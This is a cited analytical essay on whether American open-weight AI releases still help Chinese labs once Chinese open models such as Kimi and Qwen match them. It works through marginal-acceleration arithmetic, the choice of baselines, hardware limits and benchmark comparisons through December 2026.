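# Does an American open-weight release still help China once Chinese open models match it?

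## Open-weight models and how Chinese labs came to lead them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Meta made such models popular in 2023, and many Chinese labs began by building on Meta's. By the summer of 2025, the strongest open-weight models came from China.

That reversal matters for a dispute about American releases. A standard security objection to publishing a model is that it gives the model to a rival state's labs along with everyone else. One reply is that an American model adds almost nothing if Chinese labs already have open models that are as good or better. This reply became prominent in August 2025, when OpenAI published two open-weight models called gpt-oss.

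### What a developer publishes

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, consists mostly of billions or trillions of numbers called weights, or parameters. During training, the model takes in vast amounts of text while an algorithm keeps adjusting the weights, until the model can predict text and then produce it, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. The weights hold most of what the model has learned. Anyone with the weights file and enough hardware can run the model.

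Developers usually train models in two phases. Pre-training uses by far the most text and gives the model its broad knowledge. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and work through problems. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) outlines both phases. The company pre-trained gpt-oss on a mostly English, text-only dataset that emphasised science, coding and general knowledge. For post-training it used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, and then a large amount of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to good results. This process produced reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Users can set gpt-oss to low, medium or high reasoning effort, and the higher settings take longer to answer.

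The best-known American developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) mostly sell access to their models and keep the weights private. Forlini (2026), in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*, explains that a customer of such a closed model sends a prompt through an interface called an API and gets a response back. With an open-weight model, the customer can run the model on their own machines and train it further, for example on a company's own documents. This further training, called fine-tuning, adapts the model to a new job so that the customer doesn't have to build one from scratch.

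Publishing a model's weights does not give outsiders everything they would need to reproduce it. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves the term "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code. Few companies release all of this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which included the account of the training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Companies still differ in how much they share. Nvidia publishes much of the data behind its Nemotron models. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) reports that OpenAI released the gpt-oss weights but kept the data and methods behind its most advanced models private. Two releases with the same scores can therefore differ considerably in what they give outsiders besides the weights.

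Those scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as programming problems or exam questions, with a rule for marking them. Some rankings use votes instead. On Chatbot Arena, for example, users compare and rate the outputs of competing models. Most claims about who is ahead rest on these scores and rankings, but both can mislead. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford study of Chinese open-weight models, that developers often report their own results, that companies can game leaderboards, and that many tests don't measure quite what they are supposed to. They cite the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, which found that many leading models performed differently under independent testing than in their developers' reports. They still think benchmarks are useful for comparing Chinese models with others, especially indices that pool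 many tests.

### Why a release reaches rivals too

A company that sells access to a closed model can watch how people use it, turn a customer away, or withdraw the model. Publishing the weights means giving up that control. The files go onto a public site, usually Hugging Face, where anyone can copy and share them. If the developer later regrets the release, it can delete its own page but not other people's copies, and in most cases it won't know who has them.

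Licences make little difference to this. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence, while Alibaba's Qwen, gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 4 use Apache 2.0. According to Lambert, both licences let anyone use, modify, sell and redistribute a model as long as they keep the notice. Other licences are stricter. Those for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and for Meta's latest open model require a separate agreement from firms that sell access to the model and have more than $20 million in revenue. Such terms mostly determine who profits, and courts have yet to test many of them. It is also hard to see how an American developer would find out that a Chinese lab had quietly fine-tuned its model in breach of such terms.

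Chinese labs can therefore run an American open-weight model, fine-tune it, study its design, or use it for distillation. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A lab can distil a closed model by collecting its answers through an API, but it can run an open-weight model in-house, where the teacher's developer can't see what the lab is doing.

Computing hardware is the remaining limit, but a weak one for a serious lab, because the larger gpt-oss model runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the most powerful chips for training AI. A government can try to block chip shipments, but nobody can recall model weights that have already been downloaded.

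### From Llama to DeepSeek-R1

The chip controls came a month before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and Meinhardt and colleagues describe the two events as a double shock to Chinese developers. Commentators in China asked why the breakthrough had not happened there, and labs rushed to produce their own models. Many Chinese labs at first built on Meta's Llama models and their architecture (the design of the network). Meta released the first LLaMA in February 2023, Llama 2 that July, Llama 3 in April 2024, and Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters, in July 2024.

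This is a very clear case of an American release helping Chinese developers, but the help was short-lived. DeepSeek, a startup in Hangzhou, released its V2 model in May 2024 and V3 in December. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, had been developing its Qwen models since well before DeepSeek became famous, and released Qwen2.5 in September 2024.

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model. Its capability and efficiency startled investors so much that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, suffered the largest single-day loss in market value of any company in US stock market history. Specialists had less reason to be surprised, because some had followed DeepSeek's earlier work and AI scientists around the world already knew some of its methods. One was the mixture-of-experts design, which splits a network into many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each piece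 of text, reducing the computing needed for each answer. The French company Mistral had used it in Mixtral in December 2023. DeepSeek built a particularly effective version, and the reduced need for computing appealed to Chinese labs that were short of chips. These labs continued to use ideas that developers elsewhere had already tried, even as they stopped needing Llama.

DeepSeek also loosened its licence terms with R1. It had restricted redistribution and large-scale commercial use of V3, but it released R1 under the MIT licence. Alibaba made a similar change with its next generation of models.

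### Chinese labs take the lead

That generation, Qwen3, came out in April 2025. MiniMax released M1 in June. In July, the startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, released GLM-4.5. Even Baidu, whose chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates for closed models, released its Ernie 4.5 models openly in June.

Many Chinese companies chose to release open weights partly because they were behind. In *OpenAI's open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up*, Gordon cites Helen Toner, director of strategy at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who says that a leading company has a valuable asset and every reason to charge for it, while a follower that can't compete at the frontier (the highest level of capability any developer has reached) can use an open release to show how advanced it is. Alibaba also had a commercial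 motive, since its executives argue that open Qwen models bring customers to its cloud service. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that a company short of chips gains from letting others host its model, but that the chip controls do not fully explain the Chinese preference for open weights.

OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, after all of these. The two models, with 117 billion and 21 billion parameters, were OpenAI's first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Earlier that year, chief executive Sam Altman had conceded that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on openness. Gordon said American AI was in the rare position of "following, not leading".

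The release of gpt-oss did not reverse the shift toward Chinese models. In September 2025 Qwen passed Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face. That month, according to Meinhardt and colleagues, 63% of the new fine-tuned or otherwise derived models on the site were built on Chinese models. Downloads are a rough measure, because nobody can count what people do with a model on their own machines, but by December gpt-oss also ranked below 22 Chinese releases on Chatbot Arena.

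Chinese labs kept up their pace of releases in 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5 in February and GLM-5.2 in June. On 17 July Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and three days later it stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. It promised to release the full weights by 27 July, which would let other companies run the model on their own hardware and meet some of the demand. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reported that week that Chinese open-weight models already held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can access hundreds of competing models. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August.

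Moonshot announced its next flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). People could use it only through Moonshot's apps and API until the weights became public on 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the model is the same total size as K3, with about 104 billion parameters active at a time, and that Huawei had announced support for running it on its Ascend chips. Such gaps between announcement and release are common, and the later date is the one that matters when judging what a release gives other labs.

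*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that the Chinese model K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models on 3 December 2026, at a level a closed American model had reached about three months earlier. China therefore leads among models that anyone can download, while the most capable models overall are still American and closed.

### The American models of 2026

American companies have continued to release open-weight models. Nvidia kept expanding Nemotron, which ranked sixth by usage on OpenRouter in early October, the highest of any American open model; gpt-oss ranked nineteenth. Google offers Gemma 4 without the use restrictions it had attached to earlier Gemma models. Thinking Machines Lab, the startup of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released its first model, Inkling, on 15 July, two days before Moonshot unveiled K3. Later that month, Nvidia, Microsoft,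 Meta and 22 others signed an open letter defending open weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign it, according to *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026).

Two more American open-weight models came out in October. Meta released the weights of a model with 816 billion parameters on the 15th, and the title of its announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), claims a lead only among US models. A day later Reflection AI, a New York company that two former Google DeepMind researchers founded in 2024, published the weights of Beam, a model with about 500 billion parameters that it had unveiled on 5 October. In Reflection's own tests, Beam scored about as well as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had already replaced. According to *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026),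 the release also included code templates for fine-tuning, tools for measuring how a customisation changes the model, and low-level code that makes it run faster. A lab with a better model of its own might have little use for Beam and still want to read some of this material.

Meta had the top American open-weight model for less than seven weeks. On 1 December Amazon (2026) introduced Ergo, an open-weight model for software engineering and office tasks. Raschka ranks it first among American open-weight models but behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

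In 2023, a Chinese lab looking for a model to build on had good reason to download Meta's Llama. By the time OpenAI released gpt-oss, it could choose between the Chinese models R1, Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, and by December 2026 the strongest open-weight model was Moonshot's.

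## The argument and the assumptions it rests on

The claim that American releases add little to what China already has is older than gpt-oss. In November 2024 Reuters reported that six Chinese researchers had built ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting military decisions, on an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Chinese army's leading research body. The chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, citing the need to keep American AI out of China's hands, backed a bill that could in effect stop American developers from publishing weights. According to Fortune (2024), Meta replied that the role of one outdated American model was "irrelevant" when China was investing so heavily in AI.

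Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* gave a better reason for calm. It argued that China's use of the first Llama was no threat because many Chinese models matched or surpassed American ones. A think-tank essay, the Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Military Is Using Meta's AI. So What?* (2024), drew a similar conclusion because DeepSeek-V2.5 already rivalled the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on most benchmarks. But the foundation also worried about Meta's promise to keep publishing stronger models. It warned that a release well ahead of China's own models would let China "leap-frog to the state of the art overnight".

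### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An American open-weight release speeds up Chinese labs only if it gives them a capability sooner than they would otherwise have had it.
2. Chinese labs already have models that equal or exceed the released model on every capability that matters.
3. A lab gains no capability from a model that is no better than the one it already has.
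4. Therefore the release does not speed up Chinese labs.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so any dispute has to be about the premises. One premise is that Chinese models have reached parity, meaning that they equal or exceed the released model on the capability in question. Whether they have is a factual matter, and the answer can differ from one release to the next. The other two premises contain several assumptions that may be false, although they sound like common sense.

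The argument is about marginal acceleration, or how much sooner a rival's labs reach a capability because of one particular release. To estimate it, an analyst needs to know what the rival would have had without the release. Nobody can observe this baseline after the release has happened, so the analyst has to infer it from the rival's earlier models and a guess about how fast they were improving.

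### The gain in points and in months

Take one capability, say programming, and suppose that a single score measures it well. Let R be the level of the rival's best model on the day of the release, and W the level of the released model. Without the release, the rival has R. With it, the rival can use whichever model is better, so it has the larger of R and W. Its gain is the difference:

gain = max(R, W) − R = max(0, W − R)

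If R is at least as high as W, the gain is zero.

Benchmark points mean little to someone worried about a race, so it helps to convert the gain into time. Let t be the release date and T(W) the date on which the rival would have reached W unaided:

time gained = max(0, T(W) − t)

Labs also need time to adopt a model, since they have to test it and fit it into their own systems. If adoption takes a months, the formula becomes:

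time gained = max(0, T(W) − t − a)

Suppose the rival's best model scores 60 on programming and the rival improves by 2 points a month. A release that scores 55 doesn't help the rival, which has already passed that level. A release that scores 70 saves it at most 5 months, the time it would have needed to gain those 10 points by itself. If adopting the release takes 2 months, the gain falls to at most 3 months.

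Those months are the time the rival saves in reaching 70, but the advantage may not last. If the rival's labs can build on the released model and keep improving from there, they stay ahead of where they would have been without it. If they can only run it, the advantage ends once their own models reach 70.

Suppose the comparison also includes a second capability, finding security flaws in software. The rival scores 40 on it and improves by only half a point a month. A release that scores 55 on programming and 44 on finding flaws is behind the rival on average, 49.5 to 50. But it is 4 points better at finding flaws, a lead that would take the rival 8 months to close at its own pace, before subtracting adoption time. With several capabilities, the gain is zero only if R is at least as high as W on every one of them, and a higher average doesn't guarantee that.

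Uncertainty about R also weakens the conclusion when the two models are close. Suppose a release scores 60 and the best estimate of the rival's level is also 60, but the true level is equally likely to be 55 or 65. The rival gains 5 points if its level is 55 and neither gains nor loses if it is 65, so the expected gain is 2.5 points. The argument is therefore weaker when the models are "about equal" than when China has a clear lead.

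### From marginal risk to marginal acceleration

The reasoning comes from an earlier debate about misuse. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed judging open-weight models by their marginal risk, meaning the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible. For example, an open model that gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens adds less risk if a web search gives the same information.

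The framework proposed by Kapoor and colleagues has six steps. An analyst first describes the threat and the people behind it, then works out how much of the risk exists without open models and what defences are already in place. The fourth step is to look for evidence that open models increase the risk. The analyst then considers how easily new defences could counter any increase, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six.

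They also tried the framework on two threats. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low in early 2024, partly because attackers had long used other automated tools. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because fine-tuned open models had made such images much easier for non-experts to produce. A general statement that open models add little risk would have been wrong about the fake images.

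The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, adopted the idea in a July 2024 report. The report's *Background* chapter sets three conditions for a marginal risk. The risk must be greater with open weights than with closed ones, it must be greater than the risk from other technologies, and it must come from future releases "over and above" models whose weights are already public. The third condition is very close to the parity argument. Export-control law similarly tests whether a buyer could get a comparable product abroad. But the NTIA also warned that the existence of other unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute one more.

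Marginal risk is different from marginal acceleration. Marginal risk, as Kapoor and colleagues use the term, is about added misuse by anyone, including people with no other way to get the capability. Marginal acceleration is about a small number of labs that already employ good researchers and own chips. Defences matter a great deal for marginal risk, but not for acceleration. A better spam filter reduces the harm from AI-written scams but doesn't slow down a lab in Hangzhou. A model's refusals also matter less to a lab, because the model wouldn't refuse most of what the lab wants from it, such as better programming.

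A release can help Chinese labs and criminals to different degrees. A small, convenient American model might add nothing to what Alibaba can do and still be the easiest one for a criminal to use. A release with detailed training notes might save a lab months of work even if it is of no use to a scammer.

NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations* chapter treats faster development in "countries of concern" as a problem of its own. With a released model, a company there could skip the cost of training and spend the money on products, and the government could move its subsidies elsewhere. Developers could learn about the model's architecture and how it was trained. The country would also need fewer advanced chips to get comparable performance, which would undercut US chip controls. The chapter started from the observation that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models from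 other countries, so W was usually above R. By the summer of 2025 this was no longer true of China. Even in 2024, the NTIA called the size of the effect "unknown".

### Four assumptions

The formulas describe a release only by its performance, so the argument assumes that a release can help only through its performance. People don't usually choose models that way. Meinhardt and colleagues note in their Stanford HAI study that users liked DeepSeek's V3 and R1 because they were free to adapt, fairly cheap to run and good enough for many jobs, even where other models performed better. A Chinese firm could prefer an American model for the same reasons. A lab might also study a model's design without using the model, as several Chinese labs did with Llama.

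The argument also assumes that two models together are no more useful than the better one alone, which is why the formula for the gain uses only the larger of R and W. But if, to use invented numbers again, the rival's model scores 60 and a release with different strengths scores 58, a lab might reach 63 by combining them. It would then have gained 3 points from a model worse than its own, perhaps by having each model check the other's answers or by using the release as an extra teacher for distillation. In August 2025, Mowshowitz wondered in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* what the GPT-OSS models would be used for other than distillation into Chinese ones.

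Work on misuse gives this worry some support. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) studied a similar claim by AI companies, that a company can relax its safeguards without adding risk if a competitor's equally capable model has weaker ones. They argue that this is true of misuse only if bad actors gain nothing from using the two models together. They rate this condition "unlikely" to hold, because models with different strengths can enable more harm in combination than either does alone. A lab could plausibly benefit from combining models too, though this finding gives little indication of how much. A lab with a strong model and its own methods for generating training data may get very little from a second, slightly weaker one.

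A third assumption is that the rival's progress does not depend on Western models. T(W) is the date on which the rival would reach W *unaided*, and Chinese labs may not have been working unaided. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* states that DeepSeek drew on OpenAI's closed o1 model for inspiration and training. The earlier Just Security article mentions that Alibaba's Qwen sometimes told users it was Anthropic's Claude, but this is weaker evidence, since a model can pick up such an answer from text on the web. Artzi writes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that if the claims about distillation are right, open models are largely "hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp".

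For a single release, the source of the rival's strength makes no difference to R. If a Chinese lab has a model that scores 60, a release at 55 is no better than what it has, however the lab got there. But the source does affect how fast the rival improves. In the earlier example, the rival improves by 2 points a month. If half of that came from distilling closed American models and American companies cut off this access, the rival would improve by 1 point a month, and a release at 70 would save it up to 10 months instead of 5. The value of an open release to China therefore depends partly on how well American companies protect their closed models.

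A release could also slow a rival's own development by making it dependent on American models. The NTIA suggests that foreign countries with access to good American open models may not bother to build an AI industry of their own. The formulas exclude this possibility because they never go below zero. The effect seems unlikely to matter much in China now, since so many strong labs are already established there.

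Finally, the argument assumes that the actor in question can use the rival's models. Williams and colleagues, again writing about misuse, list two conditions for this: people must know about the alternative model and be able to switch to it easily. They rate both as questionable. The same difficulty can arise within China. R is the level of the best Chinese model, but a university group or military institute with one server may be unable to run a model as large as Kimi K3, though it could run gpt-oss. For such a group, the relevant R is the level of the best Chinese model it can run.

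Resources also determine what an actor can do with the weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, distinguish four types of actor:

- ordinary users, who run models as they find them
- skilled developers with a single machine's worth of computing power
- professional teams that can retrain a whole model
- well-resourced actors with expertise and computing comparable to the developer's own

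The parity argument is most convincing for the last group, which includes DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. It is less convincing for everyone else, although smaller Chinese models such as those in the Qwen family fill much of the gap. The argument was never meant to cover terrorist groups or criminal gangs. The second Just Security article argues that a state like China may already have powerful closed models, while smaller and non-state actors may rely more on open ones.

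### Which baseline?

Two people can agree on all four assumptions and still disagree about whether a release helps China, because they compare it with different models. At least three baselines are reasonable, and the answer can depend on which one they choose. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for a release that scores 62.

| Baseline | Its level | Gain from the release | What the comparison tells you |
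|---|---|---|---|
| A leading Chinese lab's unreleased model | 66 | 0 | Whether the release helps that lab |
| The best Chinese open-weight model | 60 | 2 | Whether it helps Chinese labs that have only domestic open models |
| The best open-weight model from any country | 63 | 0 | Whether it adds to what anyone can already download |

A leading lab's baseline includes its unreleased models, which outsiders usually don't know about. Moonshot, for example, had a higher baseline than other Chinese labs in the twelve days between announcing Kimi K3.1 Pro and publishing its weights. An analyst who looks only at published models will tend to set the leading labs' baseline too low and overestimate what an American release gives them.

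For a decision about one release, the best open-weight model from any country is usually the right baseline for labs without a stronger model of their own, because a Chinese lab can download a French or American model as easily as a domestic one. But that baseline is wrong for deciding whether American companies should publish weights at all. It includes earlier American releases, so each new one looks harmless partly because of the ones before it. That decision should use a comparison with a world that has no American releases. The best Chinese open model is a better guide to that world, though an imperfect one, since Chinese labs might have progressed more slowly without American releases.

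The difference adds up over time. Suppose the best open model stands at 60, and three American companies release models at 62, 64 and 66 in quick succession. Each company can correctly say that it added only 2 points, but together they added 6. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this problem for misuse. With a "pre-AI" baseline, developers compare a model with a world without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023. With a "post-AI" baseline, they compare it with the available models that already enable the most risk, so each new model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, likewise warn that small increases can compound even when the marginal risk of each release looks acceptable.

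The case is even odder when two American companies each publish a model at 70 in the same week, because either can say that China would have had that level anyway. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two was enough to cause the disease. Each mine owner can say that the worker would have fallen ill without the exposure at that owner's mine. Some courts would still hold all the owners liable.

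Companies have not settled on one baseline. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* says OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was behind the closed frontier, including GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* says OpenAI's broader comparison with existing models, open and closed, rests on a "moving target". Z.ai, which helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues, also endorses comparing releases with the closed frontier, with the most intensive testing for those that exceed it and much less for those well below it.

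The closed frontier is a poor baseline for marginal acceleration, because a Chinese lab can't download GPT-5. An American open model could be well behind GPT-5 and still be ahead of everything a Chinese lab has. The closed frontier may be a sensible baseline for some kinds of misuse, if would-be misusers can get what they want from a closed model.

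## How closely Chinese open models match American ones

On 3 December 2026 the strongest closed model available, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. The best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323. These scores, which Raschka collected, put Kimi 31 points behind the best closed model and 14 points ahead of the best American open-weight model. People often confuse these two comparisons.

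The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro is 14 points ahead of Amazon's Ergo, so on this average Ergo's release added nothing for Chinese labs. Kimi is 31 points behind Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best model, so publishing Fable's weights would give those labs something they don't have. Commentators who call China "three months behind" usually mean behind the closed models, so their estimate doesn't imply that gpt-oss or Ergo helped a Chinese lab. China can lead among open-weight models and still be behind Anthropic.

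### American open models against Chinese open models

For each open-weight model, Raschka counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and Ergo was 175 days behind on 1 December. By 3 December those lags had grown to 93 and 177 days, which puts the leading Chinese open model about three months ahead of the leading American one.

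The three-month Chinese lead is more fragile than it sounds. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind closed models when Moonshot published its weights in late July, so it matched a level they had reached in late April. Ergo matches a level that closed models reached only in June, so it outscores Kimi K3, Moonshot's flagship of the summer, and only Chinese models released after K3 can be ahead of Ergo. Kimi K3.1 Pro had been public for 27 days when Amazon released Ergo. If Amazon had released Ergo in September, it might well have been the best open-weight model in the world, and the parity argument would have failed for it.

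For gpt-oss, the best overall comparison comes from the research group Epoch AI, whose Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. The larger gpt-oss model scores 140.8. DeepSeek's R1-0528, a May 2025 update of R1, scores 142.2, and a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, which Alibaba released eleven days before gpt-oss, scores 145.8. China was probably ahead, but the uncertainty is large. Epoch's ranges for gpt-oss (135 to 148) and the Qwen model (142 to 153) overlap.

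The American model can also be better at a particular capability without the overall score showing it. In December 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing centre, published results for gpt-oss alongside its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model Moonshot had released the month before. The table gives the percentage scores, with the closed GPT-5 for comparison.

| Test | gpt-oss (Aug 2025) | DeepSeek R1-0528 (May 2025) | Kimi K2 Thinking (Nov 2025) | GPT-5, closed (Aug 2025) |
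|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 42.2 | 36.0 | 50.5 | 65.6 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 49.5 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 73.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 42.6 | 44.6 | 56.2 | 63.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 | 89.8 |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 77.7 | 81.9 | 83.2 | 87.7 |
| GPQA (science) | 71.2 | 81.3 | 83.8 | 86.9 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 82.3 | 87.6 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
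| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 72.9 | 73.3 | 84.3 | 91.9 |

The relevant Chinese model is DeepSeek's R1-0528, because Chinese labs already had it when OpenAI released gpt-oss. It beats gpt-oss on six of the eight tests, by 0.4 to 10 points. But gpt-oss wins both hacking tests, by 6 and 14 points, and also beats DeepSeek's next model, V3.1, on both. Kimi K2 Thinking, released three months after gpt-oss, overtook it on one of the hacking tests, CVE-Bench, but was still well behind on the other, Cybench.

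This is a real problem for the claim that gpt-oss gave China nothing, though I and other readers would want more data before relying on it.

CAISI's table leaves out Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, all of which Chinese labs had by August 2025, and one of them may have matched gpt-oss at hacking. Two tests are also weak evidence about a whole field. Still, the parity argument applies to gpt-oss only if a Chinese model equals it at hacking, and the DeepSeek models don't.

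### Models that fit on one chip

The comparison changes again for a user with little hardware, because a model's weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. Compressed to 4 bits, or half a byte, each, the 117 billion parameters of the larger gpt-oss model take up about 59 gigabytes, which leaves some room on an 80-gigabyte chip. At the same compression, the Qwen3 model that outscored it would take up about 118 gigabytes and need two chips, and DeepSeek's R1 is even larger.

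A group with a single chip could not run the Chinese models that matched gpt-oss overall in August 2025. It is less clear whether a smaller Chinese model matched it that month, but one probably did by February 2026. Epoch scores the hosted, 35-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash at 144.9, about 4 points above gpt-oss, though the ranges overlap here too. Chinese models may therefore have taken up to six months after OpenAI's release to match gpt-oss for single-chip users.

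The largest models have since grown far beyond this class. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 1,400 gigabytes at 4 bits each. Storing them would require at least eighteen 80-gigabyte chips, and running the model would take additional memory. A new American model that runs on one chip and performs well could therefore help a small laboratory even when Kimi leads every ranking.

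### Distance from the closed frontier

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap was 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated averages of three months and 7 points. These figures cover open-weight models from every country, but Chinese models have led that group for most of the period.

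Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index in April 2026, a level that Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. The same month, Alibaba previewed its hosted flagship, a larger Qwen model, which scored 150.2. It was no stronger than the best Chinese model that anyone could download, which is some reason to use published models as a guide to what Chinese companies have. The capabilities of unreleased Chinese and American models remain unknown.

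Mozilla reached a similar figure by another route. METR, an American research organisation, estimates how long a task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Mozilla fitted trends to this data and found that closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open ones could. The length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so the lag is:

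5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

Mozilla also found that the task length for open models was doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up within a year, though forecasts of this kind have a poor record. In June 2026, Dborin's *Prediction* examined a popular chart whose trend line showed the gap on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index closing on 3 December 2026. Averaged over 18 benchmarks, the gap had stayed at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka found a lag of 93 days on the related Progress Index.

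Government testers have found a longer lag. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It judged the model about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

CAISI combined the results with a method from educational testing, called item response theory, which estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. Here the models are the students. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

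p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A model has a one-half chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and a higher chance when its ability is greater. CAISI estimated ability and difficulty from all its results, weighting the five domains equally, and converted them to a scale on which each additional 200 points of ability roughly triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed more than 90% of the time, so the eight-month delay corresponds to a large difference in what the models can do.

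### One model, five different lags

DeepSeek V4 Pro is a good case for seeing how much the answer depends on the test, because several groups have measured it. The second row below comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a chart that tracks 324 open models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the two cyber evaluations, which it describes in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

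| Measurement | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose and reported | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI's simulated network attack | below Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |
| CAISI's nine benchmarks | GPT-5 | about 8 months |

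Part of the spread comes from benchmarks whose questions are public. The questions and answers can end up in a model's training data. Even if they don't, a lab can train on similar problems, look for the prompt that works best, or report only the tests its model does well on. Held-out tests, whose questions the tester keeps private, are much harder to prepare for.

In CAISI's software tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro came much closer to GPT-5.5 on a public benchmark than on a private one. On the public SWE-Bench Verified, which asks models to fix real faults in published code, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 74% and GPT-5.5 solved 81%. On the private PortBench, in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%. Z.ai placed its GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it also lagged on PortBench, scoring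 42% against 61% for Opus 4.8 and clearly below the older Opus 4.6.

Other comparisons show the same pattern. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds open models 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones, but only 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. Epoch's staff also tried six models on 11 tasks from their own work, such as building data tools and drafting short research pieces. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks, which the best closed models handled fairly well.

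Tuning may not explain all of this. Many public tests have become too easy to separate strong models. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on OTIS-AIME and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, a difference of one problem in a set of 30. The kind of task also matters. CAISI's collection of hacking challenges is public, but DeepSeek V4 Pro scored only 32% on it, against 71% for GPT-5.5. PortBench is private and also a long, multi-step task, so we can't tell from its results which of these features hurts the Chinese models more.

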